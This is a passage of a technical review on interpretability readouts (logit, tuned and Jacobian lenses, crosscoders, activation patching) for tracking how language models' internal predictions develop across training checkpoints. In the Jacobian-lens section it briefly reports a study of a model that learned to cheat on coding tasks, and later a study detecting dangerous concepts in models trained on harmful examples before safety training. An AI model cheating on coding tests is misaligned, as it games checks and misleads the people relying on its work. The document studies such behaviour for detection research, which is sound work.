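The amount of English in the training data could also explain the curves. The parallel data contained 17.2 billion tokens in the ten languages and 8.8 billion in English. A further quarter of each model's training data was the same mostly English text. In total, about half of the parallel model's training text was English, compared with about a quarter of the multilingual model's. Both were trained on roughly 2.5 to 3 billion tokens of Chinese. The parallel model might therefore have kept a stronger bias toward English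 even if the sentences had not been translations of each other.

Nguyen and colleagues trained a third model that could test this, using the same English sentences as the parallel model but placing them next to unrelated text in the other languages. It averaged 22.03 BLEU when translating from English, compared with 31.12 for the parallel model, so real translations helped performance. But the published lens curves cover only the first two models. If the third model's Chinese prediction also rose gradually, the amount of English would be the more likely cause.

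A study of a different model offers some evidence that translation data strengthens English readings. In *Getting More from Less* (2024), Zhang, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B to translate questions from Swahili and Hindi into English, then tested it on sentiment questions in Chinese, Japanese and Russian, none of which were in the fine-tuning data. English answers became more prominent in the middle layers, and average accuracy across 20 languages rose from 76.9% to 84.6% when the model had to answer in the language of the question. However, the fine-tuning directly trained the model to produce English, so stronger English readings are unsurprising and may not explain the better accuracy.

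The OLMo 2 curves come from one training run per model, one language and one type of prompt. Nguyen and colleagues show the probabilities only as plots. They did not repeat the training with other seeds, compare the logit lens with another readout, or intervene on the hidden states. The contrast between an abrupt rise and a gradual one could therefore be partly due to chance.

### What a crossover can hide

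Even a reliable crossover from English to Chinese could have several causes. These invented logits show layer 30 on a prompt whose answer is "flower", before further training and after two possible changes:

| Token | Before | All Chinese tokens favoured | Chinese word learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| "flower" | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| "rock" | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 花 (flower) | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 石 (rock) | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability of "flower" | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
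| Probability of 花 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

In the third column, the only change is that the model is more inclined to answer in Chinese. 花 still leads 石 by 4, so the model distinguishes the right Chinese word from the wrong one no better than before. In the last column, that lead has doubled to 8. A plot of the correct word's probability in each language would look almost the same in both cases, but tracking a wrong Chinese word as well would show the difference.

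The logit of "flower" stays at 6, but its probability falls from 0.86 to 0.12 because the logit of the Chinese word rises. A sharp fall in English probability is therefore weak evidence that a model relies less on English. The multilingual model's English probability at layer 30 could have fallen just because the Chinese logit rose.

Wendler and colleagues counted every token that could begin the correct word, including the first byte of a Chinese character. Computers usually store a Chinese character as three bytes, and 4,096 characters share the first byte of 花. If the OLMo 2 study counted tokens this way, some of the rise in "Chinese" could come from the model predicting any Chinese character, not necessarily the right one.

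### Probes that disagree during pretraining

*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) tests whether different methods find the same language in the same hidden states. It covers the original pretraining of OLMo 2 7B and of Apertus 8B, a more multilingual model. The tests use sentences in 21 languages and ten checkpoints from each model, between 210 billion and about 4 trillion tokens.

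The decoding probe uses the logit lens to generate short continuations from a middle layer, then runs a program to identify their language. For each layer and language, the hidden-state probe fits a Gaussian distribution to hidden states from up to 100 sentences. It then calculates the probability that a new hidden state belongs to each language's distribution, without using the unembedding.

| | OLMo 2 7B | Apertus 8B |
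|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | One language clearly dominant from the first checkpoint | Sharp change between about 20% and 40% of the period |
| Decoding probe | Dominant language becomes clearer over the first 20–30% | Sharp change over the same period as the other probe |
| Agreement on the dominant language | Low throughout | Especially low |

For OLMo 2, the first 20 to 30% of the period ends at roughly 0.8 to 1.3 trillion tokens. In Apertus, after the sharp change, the dominant language had a probability of about 0.9 in the last quarter of the layers. Most of the changes in both models were in those layers.

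Bayazit and colleagues also counted how often a probe gave a probability of at least 0.6 to a language other than the sentence's own. In OLMo 2, this was uncommon with the hidden-state probe but moderately common with the decoding probe, where it slowly increased during training. They attribute the difference to OLMo 2's mostly English training, saying that its hidden states separate languages early while its output continues to favour English.

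The two probes can disagree even when both work correctly. Halfway through a Chinese sentence, a hidden state may clearly encode the input language along a direction that the unembedding ignores. The hidden-state probe would then classify the state as Chinese, while the lens could still produce English words. In the early layers, the input token alone may reveal the language. The hidden-state probe's steady result for OLMo 2 is therefore weak evidence that the model had determined its output language early.

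The first checkpoint is at 210 billion tokens, about step 50,000 of OLMo 2 7B's training, so the study doesn't cover earlier changes. The researchers also had no independent way to establish which language, if any, a hidden state was "in", and they didn't intervene on the hidden states. The results show that estimates of when a language emerges during training depend on the probe, but not which estimate is right.

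The choice of lens also affected the results in finished models. The plain logit lens gave more probability to English, while the tuned lens gave more to the language of the prompt. Wendler and colleagues had warned about this.

Instruction tuning changed the language of the readings much less than further pretraining did. Bayazit and colleagues expected it to increase English readings, because instruction data is often less multilingual than pretraining data. But when they compared base and tuned versions of models such as Apertus 8B, they found only modest differences and little systematic shift towards English. Instruction tuning can make a prediction settle at a later layer, as Zhou found, without changing the language of the readings much.

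### When patching changes the output language

Activation patching can test whether a hidden state affects the language a model produces. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used pairs of translation tasks on the same sentence, one that the model did well and one that it did badly. They copied the hidden state at the last token of the successful prompt into the unsuccessful run, one layer at a time.

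Such a patch could transfer the meaning of the sentence, the output language or both. To separate these two effects, Qian and Scherrer also used the state from a different sentence, the average state over many sentences, and the difference between the average states of the two tasks. None of these contains the meaning of the sentence being tested.

In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, they first looked at pairs where only the successful task had English as its target. They scored the patched output against the English reference translation, using a measure of overlapping characters and words:

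| State used in the patch | Layer 15 | Layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Different sentence | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Average state | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Difference between averages, added to the original state | 6.7 | 29.4 |

All four patches switched most outputs to English, so what they transferred at layer 16 did not depend on the sentence, and adding one fixed vector was enough to cause the switch.

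The meaning became transferable one layer later. When both tasks had the same target language, patching in the state from the same sentence at layer 17 improved the score by 1.79 points, while the state from a different sentence lowered it by 2.35. On multiple-choice reading questions, patching in the state from the same question in another language gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. A state from a different question left accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing.

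The order was the same in all three models that Qian and Scherrer tested:

| First layer at which patching transfers | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English as the output language | 16 of 34 | 18 of 32 | 13 of 32 |
| The meaning of the sentence | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| A specific language other than English | 24 | 28 | 24 |

The last row is the least certain. It comes from two pairs of closely related languages, Norwegian Nynorsk with Swedish and Ukrainian with Russian. In Gemma, patching changed the output language in at most 12% of cases for the first pair and 8% for the second. Patches between languages with different scripts worked better, changing up to 44% of outputs from Khmer to Chinese.

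Qian and Scherrer conclude that the models first default to English and choose another language later. But the late switch has another possible explanation. The patch replaces only one hidden state, so the rest of the prompt still contains the name of the original target language. If later layers read that name again, they could undo a patch at layer 16 even when the copied state already specified Chinese.

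### Where the lens and patching agree

Qian and Scherrer also applied the logit lens to the same prompts in Gemma. For translation from English into Russian, the total probability of Cyrillic tokens was only 0.05 to 0.10 up to layer 23, then rose to 0.38 at layer 24 and 0.97 at layer 33. When the target was Chinese, the probability of Chinese characters also began to rise at layer 24. These Gemma results agree well with the patching results, which showed the switch to most languages other than English at layers 22 to 24.

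The logit lens and patching results agree less well on English. On prompts that asked for Norwegian, the probability of tokens in the Latin alphabet rose from about 0.50 at layer 15 to 0.56 at layer 16 and 0.81 at layer 17. The timing matches the patching result, but Norwegian also uses the Latin alphabet, so the rise could reflect either language. Common English function words had a probability of only 0.012 at layer 16 and didn't peak until layer 22, at 0.47.

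The lens was therefore six layers behind patching when measured by the peak. Some of the gap may come from the comparison itself, because function words are only some of the English words that could begin a translation, and the states that switched the output to English came from prompts that asked for English, not Norwegian. Still, a low English reading at a middle layer is poor evidence that a hidden state there can't make the model answer in English.

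### What the rise of Chinese in OLMo 2 means

The OLMo 2 curves give little evidence that the model learned a new way to find the answer. At layer 24, the English word for the answer was already ahead across the checkpoints of both versions. The model evidently understood the Chinese description well enough to favour the right concept. The main change came several layers later. Turning that concept into a Chinese word may have required new computation, but the curves can't show whether it did.

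A change in the preferred output language is the most plausible explanation for the crossover. Qian and Scherrer's results show that a fixed vector can switch a model's output to English whatever the sentence means. Further training on Chinese could teach the last layers to add a similar vector for Chinese. The multilingual model may have learned this quickly because ordinary Chinese text usually continues in Chinese. The parallel model trained on text that switched between English and another language after every sentence, which might explain its more gradual change.

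Better alignment with the Chinese output tokens remains a plausible alternative explanation. In OLMo 2's original pretraining, the hidden-state probe clearly separated the languages from the first checkpoint, while the decoding probe took longer to settle, as expected if the information was present before the unembedding could decode it. But a change in the unembedding alone would affect the readings at every layer, and English stayed ahead at layer 24. Any better alignment therefore probably came at least partly from the late layers moving their states towards the Chinese tokens. Measuring how much the unembedding and the hidden states each contributed to the change at layer 30 would test this.

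Patching could further distinguish the explanations. At each checkpoint, a researcher could copy the layer-30 state from a Chinese cloze prompt into an English prompt about something else. If the model then answered in Chinese at a checkpoint where the lens still favoured English, that would show that the model could use the language choice before the lens revealed it. The Chinese word for the Chinese prompt's answer would show that the state carried the concept as well as the language, while the Chinese word for the English prompt's answer would show that it carried only the language. Qian and Scherrer tested only finished models and suggest testing further-trained ones next.

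## Refitting the readout at each checkpoint

A learned correction can make middle layers readable where the logit lens fails, but a study of training has to choose between sharing one correction across checkpoints and refitting it at each one. A shared correction keeps the readings comparable, but it may fit some checkpoints badly, and if the fit improves over training, the model's intermediate predictions will seem to sharpen. A refitted correction suits each checkpoint but also changes between them, so a rise in the readings over training may come from the correction rather than the model.

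A tuned lens can produce "Paris" by adding "the subject is France" and "the question is about a capital". If training between two checkpoints teaches the later layers to combine these two pieces of information, a lens refitted to imitate the new output may start to predict "Paris" at layer 12, even though nothing up to layer 12 has changed.

### Moving a tuned lens to a fine-tuned model

Belrose and colleagues tested whether a tuned lens still works after its model is trained further. They trained one lens for Meta's LLaMA 13B and another for Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. They trained both lenses on RedPajama, an open copy of LLaMA's training data. They then combined the LLaMA lens's matrices and constant vectors with Vicuna's unembedding, and compared this transferred lens with the one trained for Vicuna.

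On RedPajama text, the transferred lens was at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final output. On a dataset of conversations from Anthropic, the difference was not significant. Transferred lenses also did much better than the logit lens.

The worst-case gap of 0.3 bits per byte is roughly 1.2 bits per token, since an English token is about four bytes long. With a gap that large, the lens trained on Vicuna assigns Vicuna's high-probability tokens, on average, a little over twice the probability that the transferred lens does. This difference could matter for the curve of a single target token.

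Fine-tuning is also a small change compared with pretraining. The result supports sharing a correction between a base model and its fine-tuned version, but it provides little evidence about whether two checkpoints from opposite ends of pretraining can share one.

### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) introduced a readout that does not learn from the model's predictions. They wanted to know which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text.

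Suppose we add a small vector δ to the hidden state at layer k and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final state at position t and at later positions. At any such position t′, the final state changes by approximately

(∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(k,t)) δ

The part in brackets is a Jacobian, a matrix of rates of change. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of the final state changes with coordinate j of the middle-layer state. This matrix differs between prompts, because later layers use the same information differently in different contexts. The Jacobian lens therefore uses an average over prompts, over positions t, and over all positions t′ from t onwards:

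J_k = average of ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(k,t)

JacobianLens(h_k) = W_U norm(J_k h_k)

If J_k is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

Suppose a state has two coordinates, and the later layers always add twice the first to the second. The rows of the Jacobian are then (1, 0) and (2, 1), and it turns the state (1, 0) into (1, 2). If the unembedding row for "Paris" is (0, 1), then, leaving normalisation aside, the logit lens gives "Paris" a logit of 0 and the Jacobian lens gives it 2. Now suppose the later layers add this amount on half of all prompts and subtract it on the other half. The effects cancel, so the average Jacobian is the identity and both lenses give 0. Averaging keeps the effects that a state has across many contexts and removes those that depend on a particular context.

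The Jacobian lens differs most clearly from the tuned lens when two coordinates always have the same value but later layers use only the first. The data don't show which coordinate matters, so a tuned lens may give weight to both. The Jacobian gives weight only to the first, because changing the second has no effect. Neel Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, adds that later layers can do little further processing on a tiny change, so the Jacobian lens is less likely to report conclusions the model has not yet reached.

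Even after a Jacobian lens is refitted, J_k depends on every layer after k, so a change in those layers can alter the reading at layer k.

### Comparison with the logit lens

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using six sets of prompts. Each prompt required an intermediate concept that was not in the text and was not the model's next prediction, such as Mars in a question whose answer was "red". They counted how often the concept ranked among the top k tokens at any layer, for a range of k.

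The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its advantage over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and word associations, and larger on multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and misspelled words. The tuned lens did worst. In the Mars example, the tuned lens returned "red" from layer 38 on (on a scale where the last layer is 100), while the Jacobian lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also returned "Mars" and "red", but before layer 58 it returned only fragments of words.

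The team also removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the hidden states. On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the model's output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions. This is better evidence than the readings alone because it shows that the model depends more on the Jacobian lens's directions.

But the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. Through most of the network, its predictions were further from the final output than even the logit lens's. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want to find what the model is working with rather than what it will output. The best lens for tracking a prediction across checkpoints therefore depends on the target. The Jacobian lens suits an unstated concept, such as Spain in the question about Picasso,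 but it may be a poor way to track "Paris" after "The capital of France is".

Nanda attributes most of the Jacobian lens's gain over the logit lens to counting effects on future tokens. When Gurnee and colleagues counted only effects at the current position, the Jacobian lens did only slightly better than the logit lens in their tests. Nanda's example is a sentence that begins "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves "basketball" at "Jordan", though it is an unlikely next word there. A lens that counts effects on later positions should make it easier to detect. This could help test whether a model learns to store facts at a person's name before it learns to extract them.

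Gurnee and colleagues also compared four versions of a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. They looked for words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" among the top ten tokens at the start of the model's answers to 40 ordinary coding requests. These words were almost absent in the baseline, common after training on documents that described ways to cheat, more common after reinforcement learning on coding, and somewhat less common after safety training.

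This is close to tracking how a concept sharpens during training, but we can't tell from the counts whether the hidden states changed or the map to the final layer did. Applying one version's lens to another version's hidden states would help separate the two. Gurnee and colleagues also don't know when in pretraining the representations their lens reads first appear.

### Replications

Anthropic asked Nanda to review the paper, and Nanda's team repeated parts of it on Qwen 3.6 27B. They fitted the lens on 25 texts of 128 tokens each, instead of the 1,000 texts that Gurnee and colleagues used. Gurnee's team had found that a lens fitted on only ten texts still beat the other two lenses.

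| Test on Qwen 3.6 27B | Result |
|---|---|
| Multilingual prompts | Replicated |
| Misspelled words | Replicated |
| Word associations | Low scores, but Nanda counts it as replicated |
| Two-step questions | Ambiguous |
| Poetry | Not replicated |
| Arithmetic | Not replicated |

On the association test, the team's dataset accepted only one answer per prompt, and related words still ranked high. The two-step result was ambiguous because swapping the final answer's direction worked better than swapping the intermediate concept's. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy because they used pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors have a simple relationship in the model. The two failures could reflect mistakes in the replication or a weaker model. The team also had to write new test questions, so the results aren't directly comparable with the originals.

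An independent test on GPT-2 measured how high each lens ranked the model's own next-token prediction. The logit lens beat the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. This agrees with Gurnee and colleagues, who also found that the Jacobian lens was worse at this task.

A second measure is harder to reconcile with the paper. At layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, the Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting the tokens up to five positions ahead, by about 8 to 9 nats. There are several possible reasons:

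- Most of the next few tokens in ordinary text are common words and punctuation. The test didn't look for unstated intermediate concepts, where the Jacobian lens had its advantage.
- The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves less for a correction to improve.
- GPT-2 Small and Medium have only 124 million and 355 million parameters. They may do less of the multi-step processing that the lens reveals in larger models.
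- The first few positions in a text can have extreme hidden states that distort the average. Leaving out the first 32 positions improved the Jacobian lens's typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, though it still lost at every layer.

Too little text is a less likely explanation, because fitting on 150 sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference. The most useful next test would be to look for intermediate concepts in GPT-2, using questions it can answer.

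### Jacobian lenses for 24 Olmo 3 checkpoints

The dataset *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* contains measurements of the Jacobian at 24 checkpoints from all three stages of the model's pretraining. The fits used at most 128 tokens from each of 25 documents in the Pile.

A full Jacobian for this model has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The dataset includes full matrices only for the final model, at 16 layers. For each checkpoint, it instead gives the product Jᵀv at layer 20 for 32 random directions v, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. If w is a token's unembedding row, then, leaving normalisation aside, the Jacobian lens gives that token the logit

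w·(Jh) = (Jᵀw)·h

The lens scores a token by taking the dot product of the middle-layer activation with Jᵀw. Each random direction v replaces a token's row w. The same 32 directions are used at every checkpoint, so any change in Jᵀv must come from J.

Comparing these products directly is misleading. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a change at layer 20 also passes straight through to the end. This gives

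Jᵀv = v + (J − I)ᵀv

The first term, v, is the pass-through term. It is the same at every checkpoint, even before training. Only the second term depends on what the intervening layers do. (The published code adds up the effects on later positions where the formula above averages them. For texts of equal length this changes J only by a constant factor, which the final normalisation removes.)

Suppose v is (1, 0, 0), the layers of an untrained model contribute (0, 1, 0), and those of the trained model contribute (0, 0, 1). With v added, the products are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.5 even though the two contributions are orthogonal. Subtracting v from both reduces the similarity to 0. In Olmo 3, the measured similarity is 0.509 before the subtraction and 0.008 after it. With v removed, the similarity to the final model also rises steadily over training.

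Some differences between checkpoints come only from the choice of documents. When the author fitted the readout twice at the same checkpoint, using separate sets of 25 documents, the two fits had a similarity of 0.987. The similarity was 0.9735 between two checkpoints 1,814 steps apart, after training had largely converged. The author advises against interpreting differences smaller than these.

If the errors in the two fits are independent and equally large, a similarity of 0.987 means each error is about 11% as long as the true vector. Fitting on 100 documents would halve the error and raise the similarity to about 0.997.

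Mistakes in the code can cause errors larger than this noise. The author's code failed four times to match a published lens for another model before it succeeded, and every failed attempt gave plausible numbers. For example, recording the state that enters a layer instead of the one that leaves it gives the neighbouring layer's Jacobian, which had a similarity of 0.96 with the published lens. If a study changed this convention partway through its checkpoints, the change would look like drift.

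The checkpoint files track the readout but don't show whether any concept sharpens. They contain no hidden states for a prompt about France, and none of the random directions represents "Paris". The 32 random directions also can't be used to reconstruct the direction for "Paris", because on average they would capture only 0.8% of the squared length of an unrelated 4,096-coordinate vector.

To track a concept with the same method, a researcher could replace v with the difference between the unembedding rows for "Paris" and "London", including the final gain, and calculate Jᵀv at each checkpoint. This takes one backward pass per document, compared with 4,096 for the full matrix. Taking the dot product of the result and the checkpoint's hidden state would give the difference between the two logits, apart from the scaling by the final normalisation.

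### Shared and refitted lenses after safety training

*DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares shared and refitted lenses on the same hidden states, using pairs of Qwen1.5 models at three sizes. In each pair, one model had only safety training, and the other was trained on 1,000 harmful examples before the same safety training. The researchers counted dangerous concepts among the top 20 tokens of each lens reading, then subtracted the safety-only model's average count from the other model's.

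They repeated this with a Jacobian lens fitted to each model, a single Jacobian map from the original model before either kind of training, and the logit lens. All three readouts used each model's own final normalisation and unembedding.

| Difference in average count | 0.5B | 4B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens fitted to each model | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.100 |
| Shared Jacobian map from the original model | 0.136 | 0.302 | 0.242 |
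| Logit lens | −0.006 | 0.052 | 0.035 |

Both Jacobian readouts showed a difference in the same direction at every model size, so refitting alone didn't create it. But in the 4B and 7B models, the difference was more than twice as large with the shared map.

Fitting noise probably isn't the cause. When Yang and colleagues refitted the 4B lenses on three other sets of text, the difference changed by at most 0.004, whereas the shared map changed it by 0.181.

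One possible explanation is that training changed the later layers so that dangerous concepts in the middle layers had less effect on the output. A refitted lens would reflect that change, while the shared map would show what the original model's later layers tend to do with the same states. Another possible explanation is that the shared map fits one of the two trained models better than the other. The larger difference isn't necessarily more accurate, and there is no independent count of the concepts each model represents to check it against. These checks also cover only one training run at each size.

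Refitting can take a lot of compute. The 18 lenses in the full study took about 131 GPU hours, or a little over seven hours each, with 1,000 texts per lens. If the time is proportional to the number of texts, using 25 would take about 11 minutes per lens. That would make it practical to refit at dozens of checkpoints, though the results would be noisier.

### Concepts without a single token

All these lenses score individual tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found that their lens could show only "phot" when the intermediate concept was photosynthesis. They also built a version for whole words, which averages the hidden states just before a word appears and finds the direction that best separates them from the states before other words. This version returned "photosynthesis", but like the tuned lens it sometimes gave the final answer too early. It also needs a list of words in advance, and some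 concepts, such as "this passage is a critic's review", have no obvious word.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few directions, called features, chosen from a large set. It doesn't need a target word. People then interpret each feature from the texts that activate it most strongly.

In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) trained a separate autoencoder at each of six checkpoints of a Japanese and English model. Features specific to one language became more common by the middle of training, and features that responded to the same meaning in both languages became more common later. But each autoencoder learned its own set of 32,768 features, so feature 9 at one checkpoint has no particular connection to feature 9 at the next. The researchers could therefore compare the proportions of different types of feature across checkpoints,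 but not follow one feature through training.

A crosscoder solves this by learning one set of features for all the checkpoints together. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia 160M and 6.9B, at one middle layer per model. If a_c is the hidden state at checkpoint c for a given token in a text, the crosscoder calculates

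f = σ(Σ_c E_c a_c + b)

â_c = D_c f + d_c

The encoder matrices E_c combine the states from every checkpoint, and σ sets most of the results to zero, giving a single list of feature strengths, f. Each checkpoint's decoder matrix D_c then turns f into an approximation of that checkpoint's hidden state. The vectors b and d_c are learned constants.

Each column of D_c is the direction of one feature at checkpoint c. Training penalises long columns for active features, so a column stays near zero if the feature doesn't help rebuild that checkpoint's states. Suppose a feature responds to text about magazines, and its column is (0, 0) at step 512, (0, 1) at step 2,000 and (1, 2) at step 10,000. The column's lengths are 0, 1 and about 2.2, so the feature appears and then grows stronger while its direction changes.

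In both Pythia models, some features existed before training, but most began to form around step 1,000. In the 6.9B model, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that depend on repeated sequences or the wider context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

Many features also changed direction sharply around step 1,000. In Pythia 160M, their directions before and after this point were nearly at right angles, and they changed more slowly afterwards. This is a strong reason not to apply one fixed readout across that period. Pythia's unembedding also changed most around this time, as He and colleagues found.

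One weakness of crosscoders is that all checkpoints share the same feature strengths, so the later checkpoints can largely determine which texts activate a feature. An early checkpoint may respond only to the word "magazine", while a later one responds to any text about magazines. The early checkpoint's column could still have a length well above zero, because the word often appears in such texts. Ge and colleagues' comparison of column lengths with separate linear probes supports using length as a measure of strength. Individual concepts would still be worth checking, in this case by testing the early checkpoint on texts about magazines that never use the word.

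A crosscoder also measures how strongly a layer represents a feature, not whether the layer predicts a token. Applying each checkpoint's readout to the feature's column would show which tokens the feature promotes at that checkpoint.

### When to freeze, refit or report both

A frozen readout is better for finding out whether a layer's states have changed, if it fits all the checkpoints. To check the fit, a researcher can fit a readout at each end of the period and apply both to the states from both ends. If swapping the readouts changes the target's lead over its alternatives much less than training does, one readout is enough. This is most likely to work for fine-tuning or for nearby checkpoints late in pretraining. The unembedding should be frozen too, unlike in the Vicuna and Qwen1.5 comparisons, which froze only the map.

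Refitting is better for learning what each checkpoint's own later layers tend to do with a state, or for comparing checkpoints whose coordinates differ greatly. Every fit should use the same documents and conventions. Separately, repeating the fit on different documents at a few checkpoints gives the noise level. This noise should be measured on the target's lead itself, because a small change in the map can have a large effect on one pair of tokens.

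If the aim is to find out whether a new computation has formed, it is safest to report both, with the plain logit lens as a reference that needs no fitting. The combination narrows down the explanations:

| Frozen readout | Refitted readout | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The layer's states have changed in a way that favours the target under both readouts |
| Rises | Stays flat | The states have moved into line with the frozen readout, but the target was already readable in the model's earlier coordinates |
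| Stays flat | Rises | The later layers or the unembedding have changed, or the states have changed in a way the frozen readout misses |
| Stays flat | Stays flat | Neither readout detects sharpening |

Even when both rise, the lower layers may only have made an existing answer easier to read, so activation patching at both checkpoints is still worth doing.
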